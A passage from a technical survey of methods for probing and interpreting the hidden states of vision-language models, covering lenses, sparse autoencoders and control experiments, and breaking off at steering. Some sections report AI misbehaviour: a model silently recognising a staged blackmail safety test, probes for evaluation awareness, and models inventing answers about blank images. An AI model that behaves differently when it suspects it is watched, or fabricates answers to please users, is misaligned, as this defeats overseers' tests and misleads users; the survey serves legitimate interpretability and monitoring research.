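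The linear probe in these comparisons took the same graphs as input, not the hidden states, so the results do not show that correlations between neurons reveal more than an ordinary linear probe would. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared graph probes with linear probes on hidden states in the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5, and the graph probes performed better at both sizes. But some of this advantage may come from the graph network's nonlinearity rather than from the graph. A nonlinear probe on the hidden states would be a fairer comparison.

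The accuracies in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models* are probably also a little too high. According to its supplement, each is the best test score reached at any point in training, so the stopping point was chosen using the test data. This matters most where the two probes differ by only one or two points.

### Logit lens and tuned lens

Every language model already contains something like a linear probe for each token in its vocabulary. This is the final linear layer, whose scores are called logits. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that layer to hidden states from earlier in the model:

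lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

W_U is the weight matrix of the final layer, and norm is the rescaling that normally comes just before it. If the word "red" ranks near the top at a middle layer, the hidden state there already resembles one that would make the model output "red". The method needs no labels or training.

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which may encode information differently from the last one. It can also return only single tokens, many of which are fragments of words. Visual tokens add another difficulty, because vision-language models usually learn from the text that follows an image, so their training doesn't teach them to predict a sensible next word in the middle of one.

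The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first applies a learned correction, A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ. Researchers fit the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ for each layer on ordinary text, so that the layer's scores come as close as possible to the model's final scores. The correction helps with early layers, but because it is fitted to match the model's final output, it might discard information that has no bearing on that output.

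### How much of the picture is left in the output scores?

Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple measured how much is discarded. They used 2,400 CLEVR scenes, 300 for each number of objects from three to ten. The objects are cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colors, two sizes and two materials. They also made versions of each scene corrupted with random noise or blur. For every object, they asked the model whether the scene contained it, using the shortest description that singled it out, such as "gray rubber cube". They asked as many questions about absent objects, and always requested a one-word reply.

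A yes or no takes a single bit, so an efficient model could discard nearly everything else about the scene before answering. The researchers trained small neural networks to recover various properties at the point where the model was about to reply. Some read a hidden state. Others read the tuned lens's scores for the top two tokens at every layer, or the highest final logits, in sets of different sizes. L is the number of layers, between 33 and 41 in the models they studied. Qwen3-VL 8B gave these accuracies:

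| What the probe reads | Target's color | Target's material | Target's size | Colors of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Tuned lens, two tokens, all layers | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Top 2 logits | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Top L logits | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Top 2L logits | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
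| Top 5L logits | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Top 15L logits | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Some of this information came from the question, not the picture. Every description included the target's shape, so the perfect score for shape at the best hidden layer is no evidence that the model extracted it from the picture. Many descriptions also included the color. The researchers therefore separated the properties included in a question from those left out. Probes scored lower on the omitted properties but could still recover them with high accuracy from as few as L/2 logits.

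Probes scored slightly higher for color on the top L logits than on any hidden layer. The model computes these logits from its last hidden state, so they cannot contain information that the state lacks. The scores were higher because color is easier to learn from a few dozen numbers than from 4,096.

The last row of the table shows the opposite problem, in which the probe failed to learn to read information that was present. With 15L logits, roughly 500 to 600 numbers, accuracy for the target's color fell to 0.12, the same as guessing. The researchers had ranked the logits once for the whole training set, so the top 15L logits include the top L, and a probe could have scored 0.84 by ignoring the rest.

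Fedzechkina and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, in which the probe learns accidental patterns in the training data, and they think more data might prevent some of it. Training may also have failed in a simpler way, since a probe that gives every picture the same label would score exactly at chance for every property of the target. Either way, a researcher who had tried only the largest set could not have told from the color score that anything was wrong. Trying several input sizes and probes is a simple precaution before concluding that a model does not encode something.

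Two tokens at L layers make 2L numbers, so the tuned-lens scores can be compared directly with the top 2L final logits. The final logits were a better readout of the target's color in all three models (Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-1.6 7B and Llama 3.2 11B Vision), but a worse readout of the number of other objects in Qwen3-VL. They are useful for studying models whose hidden states are not public, since some providers disclose the top logits and users can estimate them by asking the same question many times. Access to these logits also creates a privacy risk, because they can reveal details of a photograph unrelated to the question.

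### LatentLens

The logit lens compares a visual token with single words, but part of a picture may correspond better to a word in a particular context. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran about three million image captions through a language model and stored the words' hidden states at eight layers. To interpret a visual token, they find the five stored hidden states with the highest cosine similarity to it and return the corresponding words with their captions. For a patch of a building, one match was "stories", and its caption, about a building with many stories, makes clear that the word means floors rather than tales.

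The researchers tested LatentLens on 15 vision-language models. They built nine of these by joining each of three language models to each of three vision encoders and training only the projector. They gave GPT-5 the image with a box around the patch and its neighbors, along with the five words, and had it judge whether any of the words fitted. On average over all models and layers, GPT-5 found a fitting word for 68% of visual tokens with LatentLens, 32% with a comparison to the model's input word vectors, and 24% with the logit lens. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens. On 1,020 examples, agreement between GPT-5 and the researchers' own ratings was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

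An example from LatentLens shows why the logit lens does badly. On a picture of printed text, LatentLens matched a visual token to "couch", the word in the image, while the logit lens returned "potato", a plausible next word after "couch".

The 68% comes from a generous test. A visual token passed if one of five words was right, and a word could count as right if it was only conceptually related to the patch or described another part of the picture. LatentLens draws its words from image captions and completes word fragments, while the logit lens draws from all tokens, including fragments and punctuation. Some of LatentLens's lead may therefore come from its better vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of captions may influence the judgments.

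Results also varied between the six existing models. Molmo-7B-D averaged 86%, LLaVA-1.5 7B and Qwen2-VL 7B averaged between 55% and 62%, and two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT 34B and Qwen2.5-VL 32B, averaged only 33% to 35%. The researchers do not know why the larger models gave weaker results.

The method takes fairly little compute. Processing the captions took about two hours of GPU time per language model. In a test on three models, using 1% of the stored hidden states gave 67%, compared with 72% for the full set.

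Visual tokens at the first layer usually matched word vectors from the middle layers of the language model, often layer 8 or 16. They enter the model in a form that text reaches only after several layers. This helps explain why they looked meaningless in earlier work, which compared them with input word vectors or final-layer vectors. The researchers did not test whether these interpretations affect the model's answers.

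### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were a final one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates what the remaining layers would do with it. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measure how a small change in a hidden state at one layer changes the final hidden states at the same token and all later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which they average over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

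J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)), so the logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix. The top-ranked words are those that the hidden state tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. In an example with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this readout detected the model's recognition of a face in an image.

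Like the logit lens, the J-lens is limited to concepts that fit into one token, although the researchers describe extensions to phrases. Its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. Because the lens relies on averaging, it can also miss an effect that a hidden state has only in unusual contexts.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. It sorts hidden states into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readouts. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. They present the work as preliminary.

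A small trial on LLaVA-1.5 7B suggests that the J-lens can show what is in an image even when the model answers wrongly. The model was given 39 photographs without a lamp and answered yes every time it was asked whether there was one. At the visual tokens, however, the lens gave objects in the picture a median rank of 16 among 32,000 vocabulary entries, compared with 111 for "lamp" and 430 for an absent object that the question did not mention. The question came before the image, so the visual tokens could draw on it, which probably explains why "lamp" ranked above the other absent object. When the question was changed to a choice between a lamp and the object actually shown, the model chose correctly in at least 75 of 78 attempts.

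In this trial, the ordinary logit lens separated present from absent objects as well as the J-lens did, so the Jacobian was not needed. The Jacobian did help in the vision encoder, which has no vocabulary of its own. Applying the language model's vocabulary directly to the encoder's vectors gave chance-level results, while a J-lens recovered some object names. The signal was weak, though. It appeared only after averaging over all patches and correcting for words that score high on every image, and the test used only 45 candidate words.

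### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for features that nobody has named in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the hidden state from that list. In the basic version,

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each entry of f is a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it. They can also switch a feature off and see whether the model's output changes.

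A probe can take the features as input. They lose whatever the reconstruction leaves out, but researchers hope they make a property easier to learn. If one feature already stands for "traffic light", a probe that uses it should need only a few labeled pictures.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes on sparse-autoencoder features with ordinary methods such as logistic regression, using 113 text-classification tasks known as SAE-Probes. It focused on conditions where ready-made features should help most: few labeled examples, one label much rarer than the other, mistakes in the labels, and test data unlike the training data. The sparse-autoencoder probes won on some individual tasks. But adding them to the set of ordinary methods, and choosing the most promising method for each task, did not consistently improve the results. A researcher who has labels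 therefore has little reason to begin with a sparse autoencoder, although the study tested only text models and the features might be more useful for visual tokens.

Labeling the features has also proved difficult. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a commentator's overview of the field, reports that different teams obtained different features from the same model. A feature that researchers labeled "God" might also respond to vaguely awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. A sparse autoencoder is still useful when researchers do not know what to look for and so cannot label examples.

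### From hidden states to written descriptions

A natural language autoencoder describes a hidden state in full sentences, whereas a list of words or features still needs interpreting. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a text about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only that text and tries to reproduce the hidden state. The researchers train both with reinforcement learning, rewarding them when the reconstruction is close to the original.

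The method needs no labels, and its descriptions can express things that no single token could. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code in which a phrase helps the reconstructor even though its plain meaning is false. Because the verbalizer is a language model, it can also write a plausible sentence that the hidden state does not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, and they used independent methods to check the cases they report.

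Their main application was an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one test, the model declined an opportunity to blackmail an engineer without mentioning that the situation might be staged, but the descriptions of its hidden states mentioned a safety evaluation. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated that the model recognized a test in more than 5% of cases in 10 of 16 evaluations, though in most of them the model almost never said so in its own text. A probe trained on labels would have found this only if someone had thought to look for it.

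Anthropic now prioritizes detecting what a model does not put into words. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team long aimed for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now focuses on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect a model's hidden states directly. The team also investigates unwanted behavior, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

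## How can one tell that the knowledge is in the model and not in the probe?

A probe learns from labeled examples, so it may score well because of what it memorized, even if the model's hidden states contain little information about the property. It may also pick up cues from the wording of a question, or from a background that several pictures share. Researchers run control experiments to exclude these explanations, but some popular controls exclude less than they seem to.

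### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. They also created a control task with the same 45 labels, in which each distinct word got one random label and kept it wherever it appeared, so "walk" might be labeled a preposition in every sentence. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method, assigning each distinct word a random label and relabeling the whole data set to match.

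These labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can predict them only by working out which word it is reading and remembering that word's label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
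| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real task and by 21.6 points on the control task. It could have reached most of its real-task score by memorizing each word's usual part of speech, so that score is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the network to ten hidden units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and made it much more selective. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, was then the most popular way to limit a probe, but it did not reliably help.

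Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). A word's identity is probably easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorizes.

In a study of pictures, researchers can assign labels by kind of object instead of by word. Every banana might get the label "blue" and every fire engine "pink", whatever their real colors. A probe that does well on these labels can recognize objects and memorize a color for each. On ordinary photographs, such a probe could score well on the real color task without reading any color from the picture.

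*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task looks nothing like language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best way to solve the task is to memorize each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst of the probes compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Selectivity can mislead because control accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. If the hidden states make it easy to identify each word, even a modest probe can memorize the labels.

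### Why shuffled labels exclude so little

Multimodal studies tend to use a simpler control, in which every example gets its own random label. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, which studies how an added answer option can make a model fail. They showed models computer-generated scenes of two objects, such as a sphere and a cube, and asked about their relative position. A model might choose correctly between "left" and "right" but switch to "behind" when that was added as an option. The researchers selected 55 such cases from seven models. In each case, the model was always right with two options, and adding a third lowered its accuracy by at least 80 points.

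To test whether the model still encoded the correct relation, they trained a linear probe on the last token of the prompt. The training set for each model had 800 prompts that the model had answered correctly, split equally among left, right, front and behind. The test set had 7,443 prompts on which the models had chosen the added, wrong option. On average over the seven models, the probe recovered the true relation 99.8% of the time. It cannot have done this by reading off the model's upcoming answer, because all of those answers were wrong.

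Ma and colleagues then shuffled the 800 training labels and trained the probe again. It fitted 99.1% of the shuffled labels, but on the test scenes it gave the true relation only 24.5% of the time, about the 25% expected from guessing. They concluded that memorization could not explain the original result.

However, the 24.5% was almost guaranteed. Swapping the labels "left" and "right" throughout a shuffled training set produces another, equally likely shuffle, and a probe trained on it will give the same answers with those two words exchanged. The same is true of any other pair of labels. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the probe therefore gives each of the four answers equally often for any test picture, and is right a quarter of the time. This holds for any model and any probe, however large. It would hold even if every test picture were also in the training set, because a shuffled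 label matches the true one only a quarter of the time.

The 99.1% is more informative because it shows that a linear probe can memorize 800 arbitrary labels. The 99.8% on unseen scenes already rules out memorization of individual training examples, so the shuffle adds no further evidence against it. Neither result rules out that the probe relied on something that recurs across scenes and tends to go with one label. Hewitt and Liang's control addresses this because its random labels recur along with the words.

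Shuffling labels is more useful when it preserves a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a text model's written reasoning into another run will lead to a correct answer. Copying works more often from early positions in the reasoning than from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all the hidden states at a position the same random label, following Hewitt and Liang. Another shuffles the real labels only among hidden states at the same position. A probe that detects only position would do equally well on these shuffled labels and the real ones. All 50 probes did better on the real labels, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A study of color could likewise shuffle labels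 only among pictures of the same kind of object.

### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how much training a probe needed. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) propose measuring this in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states for a set of pictures, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. If a probe can easily learn to predict the labels from the hidden states, the message can be short.

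In the version called online coding, Alice sends the first t₁ labels without any help, at a cost of log₂K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block, they train again on everything sent so far, and so on. The total length is

L = t₁ log₂K − Σ log₂ p(label | hidden state)

where the sum runs over all the later labels and each p comes from a probe that has not yet seen that label. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. A probability of 0.5 costs one bit, and a probability of 0.01 costs 6.6.

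Suppose there are 80 pictures of red or green traffic lights. The table compares the real labels with a control task, assuming for simplicity that the probe gives the right label the same probability throughout each block:

| Pictures | Probe trained on | Real task: probability | Real task: bits | Control task: probability | Control task: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | nothing | 0.50 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
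| 11–20 | 10 pictures | 0.80 | 3.2 | 0.50 | 10.0 |
| 21–40 | 20 pictures | 0.90 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 14.7 |
| 41–80 | 40 pictures | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 12.9 |
| Total | | | 19.2 | | 47.6 |

In the last block, the probe gives the right label a probability above 0.5 in both tasks, so its accuracy is 100% in both. The message for the control task is still two and a half times as long, because the probe had to memorize labels that followed no simple rule.

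Voita and Titov found the same pattern in ELMo. At the lowest layer, their probe was more accurate on the control task than on the real one (96.3% against 93.7%), so its selectivity would be negative. But the real labels took only 173 kilobits to encode, compared with 302 for the control labels. At the next layer, the real labels took 96 kilobits and the control labels 515. The code lengths also changed little across ten probe designs, whereas the accuracies depended on the design.

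Another version, variational coding, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. Voita and Titov reached the same conclusions with variational and online coding, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that online coding usually gives the tighter estimate. Online coding is also easier to run, since it only requires training an ordinary probe on increasingly large parts of the data.

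### Usable information

A related measure gives the number of bits a finished probe saves per picture. It is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the hidden state, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

usable information = H(Y) − average of −log₂ p(correct label)

H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, which is 1 bit when there are two equally common labels. The average is the probe's log loss on pictures it did not train on.

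For the six traffic lights in the first section, the probe assigned the correct colors probabilities of 0.88, 0.73, 0.38, 0.38, 0.73 and 0.88. The log losses are 0.18, 0.45, 1.41, 1.41, 0.45 and 0.18 bits, which average 0.68. The usable information is therefore 0.32 bits, at an accuracy of 67%. Another probe might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on nine pictures out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth. Its accuracy would be 90%, but its usable information would also be 0.32 bits, because the one confident mistake adds such a large loss.

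Like AUROC, the measure corrects for rare labels. In the earlier example with 95 green lights out of 100, H(Y) is only 0.29 bits, and a probe that always gives green a probability of 0.95 provides no usable information.

As Voita and Titov explain, the expected saving cannot exceed the mutual information between hidden states and labels, which is what an ideal predictor could extract. A weak probe may extract much less, so a measured saving applies only to the kind of probe used. Neither the saving nor the description length shows whether a probe relies on a shortcut, because a shortcut is often the simplest rule available and can produce both a short message and a low log loss.

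### Blank and noisy images

With a multimodal model, researchers can remove the picture and keep the question, a control that text models do not allow. Ma and colleagues replaced their scenes with white images, extracted the hidden states again and trained new probes. Average accuracy fell from 99.8% to 13.7%, so the question alone does not explain the probe's success.

That 13.7% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because of how they chose the examples. The model had answered the training prompts correctly, so if it favors "behind" whenever that is an option, "behind" will often be the true answer in the training prompts that offer it. In the test prompts, the model had wrongly chosen the added option, so a probe that had learned this preference would do worse than guessing. Consistent with this, the probe gave the added option 0.345 more probability than the true relation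 on average. The list of options evidently carried some information about the labels, which a comparison with 25% would not have revealed.

Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, studied what models do when there is nothing to see. They put 1,000 questions to each of nine models, first with the original photograph and then with a black image of the same size. A linear probe at the last text token distinguished the two conditions with at least 99% accuracy at its best layer in every model. It did equally well when random noise replaced the black image. When the ordinary photographs were given random labels instead, accuracy averaged about 48% across three models, which is near chance, as it must be when there is no real difference to detect.

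The models' behavior varied much more. Hong and Quan sorted the 9,000 combinations of model and question into four groups:

| Group | What happened with the black image | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robust refusal | The model declined to answer or said that the image was blank | 47.8 |
| Visual sycophancy | The output probabilities reflected the missing picture, but the model invented an answer | 28.1 |
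| Language shortcut | Statements such as "the image is black" became likelier, but the answer's probabilities barely changed | 18.6 |
| Perceptual blindness | Such statements did not become much likelier | 5.6 |

Visual sycophancy accounted for 71.8% of cases in Pixtral-12B and 0.9% in Qwen3-VL-32B. Of 25 such responses checked by humans, 20 gave a direct answer with no hint that the image was blank.

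Earlier versions of the study put visual sycophancy at 75.9%. They counted a case as sycophancy whenever the model's own response was more probable than a fixed refusal sentence. A model's own response is nearly always more probable than a sentence someone else wrote, even when the response is a refusal, and the test was positive in 6,827 of 6,828 cases. The correction moved 4,299 refusals out of the sycophancy category.

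Hong and Quan also narrowed their claim about the probes. The hidden states show that a picture is missing, but this does not mean they contain the correct answer when the picture is there. A photograph is easy to distinguish from a black rectangle, and almost as easy to distinguish from random noise, because neighboring pixels tend to be similar in a photograph but not in noise. An unrelated photograph would make a harder comparison, because the probe would need to detect whether the picture fits the question.

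### Text-only baselines

A simple classifier that is given only the text can show how well the wording alone predicts the labels. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) used one in a study of models that answer questions about images without really using the images. They asked the model each question with and without its image. If both responses gave the same answer in similar words, they labeled the response a "mirage". If, when the image was missing, the model said it could not answer, they labeled the response as not a mirage. They discarded cases in which the model answered both times but differently.

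Responses in the two groups might differ in topic or length, which would give a probe an easy shortcut. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini reword each question four times. When some wordings produced a mirage and others did not, they took one response of each kind as a pair, with the same image and nearly the same question. They then compared linear probes on the residual stream with a naive Bayes classifier, which predicts the label from the words of the response. Each cell gives the probe's accuracy first and the text classifier's second, in percent:

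| Model and training data | VQA-RAD (radiology) | MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | MedXpertQA (medicine) | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5-2B, pairs | 75.0 / 61.9 | 65.0 / 57.7 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 72.2 / 64.9 |
| Ovis2.5-2B, all examples | 68.1 / 75.4 | 73.1 / 81.1 | 57.1 / 67.5 | 71.4 / 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, pairs | 72.0 / 59.1 | 57.8 / 54.8 | 57.2 / 45.5 | 61.2 / 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B, all examples | 61.4 / 77.1 | 65.1 / 81.5 | 63.2 / 79.6 | 59.0 / 72.8 |

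Counting words worked better than probing the hidden states in all eight comparisons without pairing, but the probe won all eight with pairing. It therefore seems to have found information that was not in the word counts. But some of its leads are too small to mean much, because the test sets for the paired probes had at most 100 examples, and an accuracy near 65% on 100 examples has a standard deviation of about five points.

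Another probe in the study, which took as input the difference between the hidden states with and without the image, reached 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. But the labels came from comparing the model's responses with and without the image, so this probe may largely have recovered the definition of the label.

Ben-Levi and colleagues also measured how much the question's text helps the model find the right answer, compared with a prompt that just says "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the text raised the log probability of the right answer by an average of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and lowered it by an average of 0.41 on VQA-RAD. They hypothesize that mirages on MMMU-Pro often come from clues in the text, while on VQA-RAD the model behaves as if it saw an image that isn't there.

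### Telltale wording

Sometimes a researcher knows which words might give the answer away and can remove them. In *CARD*, Majumdar, Kögel and Bulling (2026) studied whether models keep track of what others have seen. In their grid-world videos, two agents hold levers that open gates for a traveler. The layout determines whether the agent of interest is close enough to see the relevant event. Probes on individual attention heads had to distinguish a true statement about whether the agent saw it, such as "the protagonist saw the traveller crossing", from its negation. Held-out accuracy ranged from 78% to 94% across four models.

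The researchers wanted these probes for a causal test. Shifting hidden states along the belief probes' directions changed 15% to 41% of the answers about what one lever-holder had seen, but at most 6% of the answers about whether it should let go of the lever. This comparison is interesting only if the probes had found a representation of belief.

In one control with shuffled labels, accuracy was between 47.4% and 52.0% across the three models tested, compared with 91.6% to 100% with the real labels. Majumdar and colleagues present this gap as high selectivity, but the symmetry argument applies here too.

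Their test of the wording is more informative. When the agent could not see the event, the true statements included an extra clause about its ignorance, which a probe could have learned to detect. The researchers removed the clause and showed the same full view of the grid with both statements. The best heads' accuracy changed by no more than two points. When they instead added the clause to captions for agents that could see the event, a probe using only the clause had close to chance accuracy.

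This rules out the clause as the explanation, but not the rest of the text. When the views were identical, only the statements differed, so the unchanged accuracy could mean that the probe never needed the video. In Qwen2-VL, the best head also reached 100% after the first quarter of the video, probably before the traveler had crossed in most cases. Majumdar and colleagues infer that the model forms the representation early, but the probe might have relied on the wording or on the position of the lever, which is visible from the start. Running the same probes with blank frames would help distinguish these explanations.

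### Splits by scene

If nearly identical pictures appear in both the training and the test set, a probe can succeed by recognizing them. Ma and colleagues rendered each scene in four versions, one for each spatial relation, and put all four in the same set. This was especially important because each picture appeared in several prompts, with the answer options in different orders.

A bad split can also lower a score. In Hong and Quan's study, the probe for Llama 3.2 11B started at 19% accuracy in the first layer and reached 100% by layer 4. Chance for two labels is 50%, although they describe the 19% as chance. This model brings in the picture through cross-attention, so before the first cross-attention layer, the hidden states for a question are identical with the photograph and with the black image. If one of these identical vectors was in the training data and the other in the test data,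 the probe would have been trained on the same vector with the opposite label. Keeping both on the same side of the split would probably have produced a score near 50%.

### Choosing the layer

Choosing the best layer on the test pictures inflates the score, just as choosing the best image position did in the diagram study. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 60% at every layer and there are 100 test pictures. The best of 28 layers would be expected to score about 70% if the layers were independent, or about 65% if they behaved like only four independent attempts.

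Nested cross-validation avoids this by choosing the layer without using the test pictures. The researcher divides the pictures into five groups, keeping all versions of a scene in the same group, and sets one group aside. Using the other four, the researcher trains probes at every layer on three groups and scores them on the fourth, rotating until each of the four has been used for scoring, and picks the layer with the best average score. A new probe at that layer is then trained on all four groups and tested once on the group set aside. The process repeats until each of the five groups has served as the test set, and the five test scores are averaged. The chosen layer may differ between rounds. For a model with 28 layers, this requires training 565 probes instead of the 140 in ordinary cross-validation, which is practical for linear probes.

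A single split can serve the same purpose. Majumdar and colleagues used 222 scenarios to train their probes and choose 56 attention heads, and another 222 to test the effect of changing those heads. Ma and colleagues chose the best layer on their test prompts, but this can't have mattered much, since accuracy was above 92% at the first layer in every model. It matters more in *Mirage Probes*, which reports the best test accuracy over all attention heads and layers. For Qwen3-VL on the paired radiology data, this was 81%, compared with 72% for the residual stream, and some of that difference is probably luck.

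Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, shows that directions built from shuffled labels can score as high as published probes. The study examines probes meant to detect whether a text-only model recognizes that it is being tested. The usual score is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at the best layer. Scored the same way, the shuffled-label directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published values for four models, each tested with two prompt formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the shuffled-label directions averaged 0.220 with one format and 0.203 with the other.

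Shuffled labels were useful here because the score takes the best layer and ignores whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5, so even a meaningless direction gets a positive score.

### Does the result depend on the prompt?

Noël's main finding is that the direction changes with the wording of the prompts. Each direction is the difference in means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text.

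Directions that came from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Directions from different pairs of wordings had a similarity of only 0.375, an angle of 68 degrees. Adding more tasks would therefore have made each direction look very reliable without bringing the directions from different wordings any closer together.

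The wording could even reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair of wordings, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about whether larger models are better at recognizing tests, and Noël reproduced both a positive and a negative correlation by changing only the prompt. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores.

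The test set was also flawed, because a direction could score well on it by responding to format. A classifier that only counted words separated the test prompts from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël concludes that the score is poor evidence that models represent being tested, not that they fail to represent it.

Researchers who probe multimodal models also have to choose how to word their questions, and often what style of picture to use. If they report a direction for "the object is red" from only one question template, it is hard to know how much of that direction depends on the template. Repeating the analysis with several templates and reporting all the results would show this.

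### What each control excludes

The controls address different problems, so a careful study needs several. None of them tests whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

| Control | Explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task with recurring random labels | The probe could easily have memorized a label for each word or kind of object | Shortcuts other than the one built into the task |
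| Labels shuffled example by example | Luck, including luck in picking the best layer, if the whole procedure is repeated | Any real cue that goes with the labels |
| Labels shuffled within groups | The probe detects only the group, such as the kind of object | Cues that vary within a group |
| Description length | The probe needed a great deal of data or a complicated rule | Simple shortcuts |
| Usable information | High accuracy that comes from a common label or hides confident mistakes | Shortcuts, and information that needs a stronger probe |
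| Blank or noisy image | The question alone explains the score | Which part of the picture matters |
| Text-only classifier | Simple cues in the wording explain the score | Cues that the classifier is too simple to find |
| Removal of telltale wording | The removed words explain the score | Other differences in the text |
| Split by scene | The probe recognizes pictures from its training data | Cues shared by different scenes |
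| Nested choice of layer | The best layer won by luck on the test set | Problems that affect every layer |
| Several prompt wordings | The result belongs to one wording | Biases common to all the wordings |

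## Does the model use the information that a probe finds?

The controls so far test the probe. Testing whether the model uses the information takes an intervention, usually ablation, steering or activation patching.

### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes something from a hidden state. In the most common version, the researcher trains a probe, scales its direction to length 1 (written ŵ) and subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

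h′ = h − (h · ŵ) ŵ

The dot means multiplying matching components and adding the products. The toy probe in the first section compared h₁ with h₂ + 1, so its direction is (1, −1)/√2. Ablation moves picture A, a red light at (3.0, 0.0), to (1.5, 1.5). It makes h₁ equal to h₂ for every other picture too, so the margin for red is always −1 and the probe classifies every light as green. The later layers then run on the altered hidden states, and the researcher counts how many of the model's answers change.

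Steering adds a direction:

h′ = h + αv

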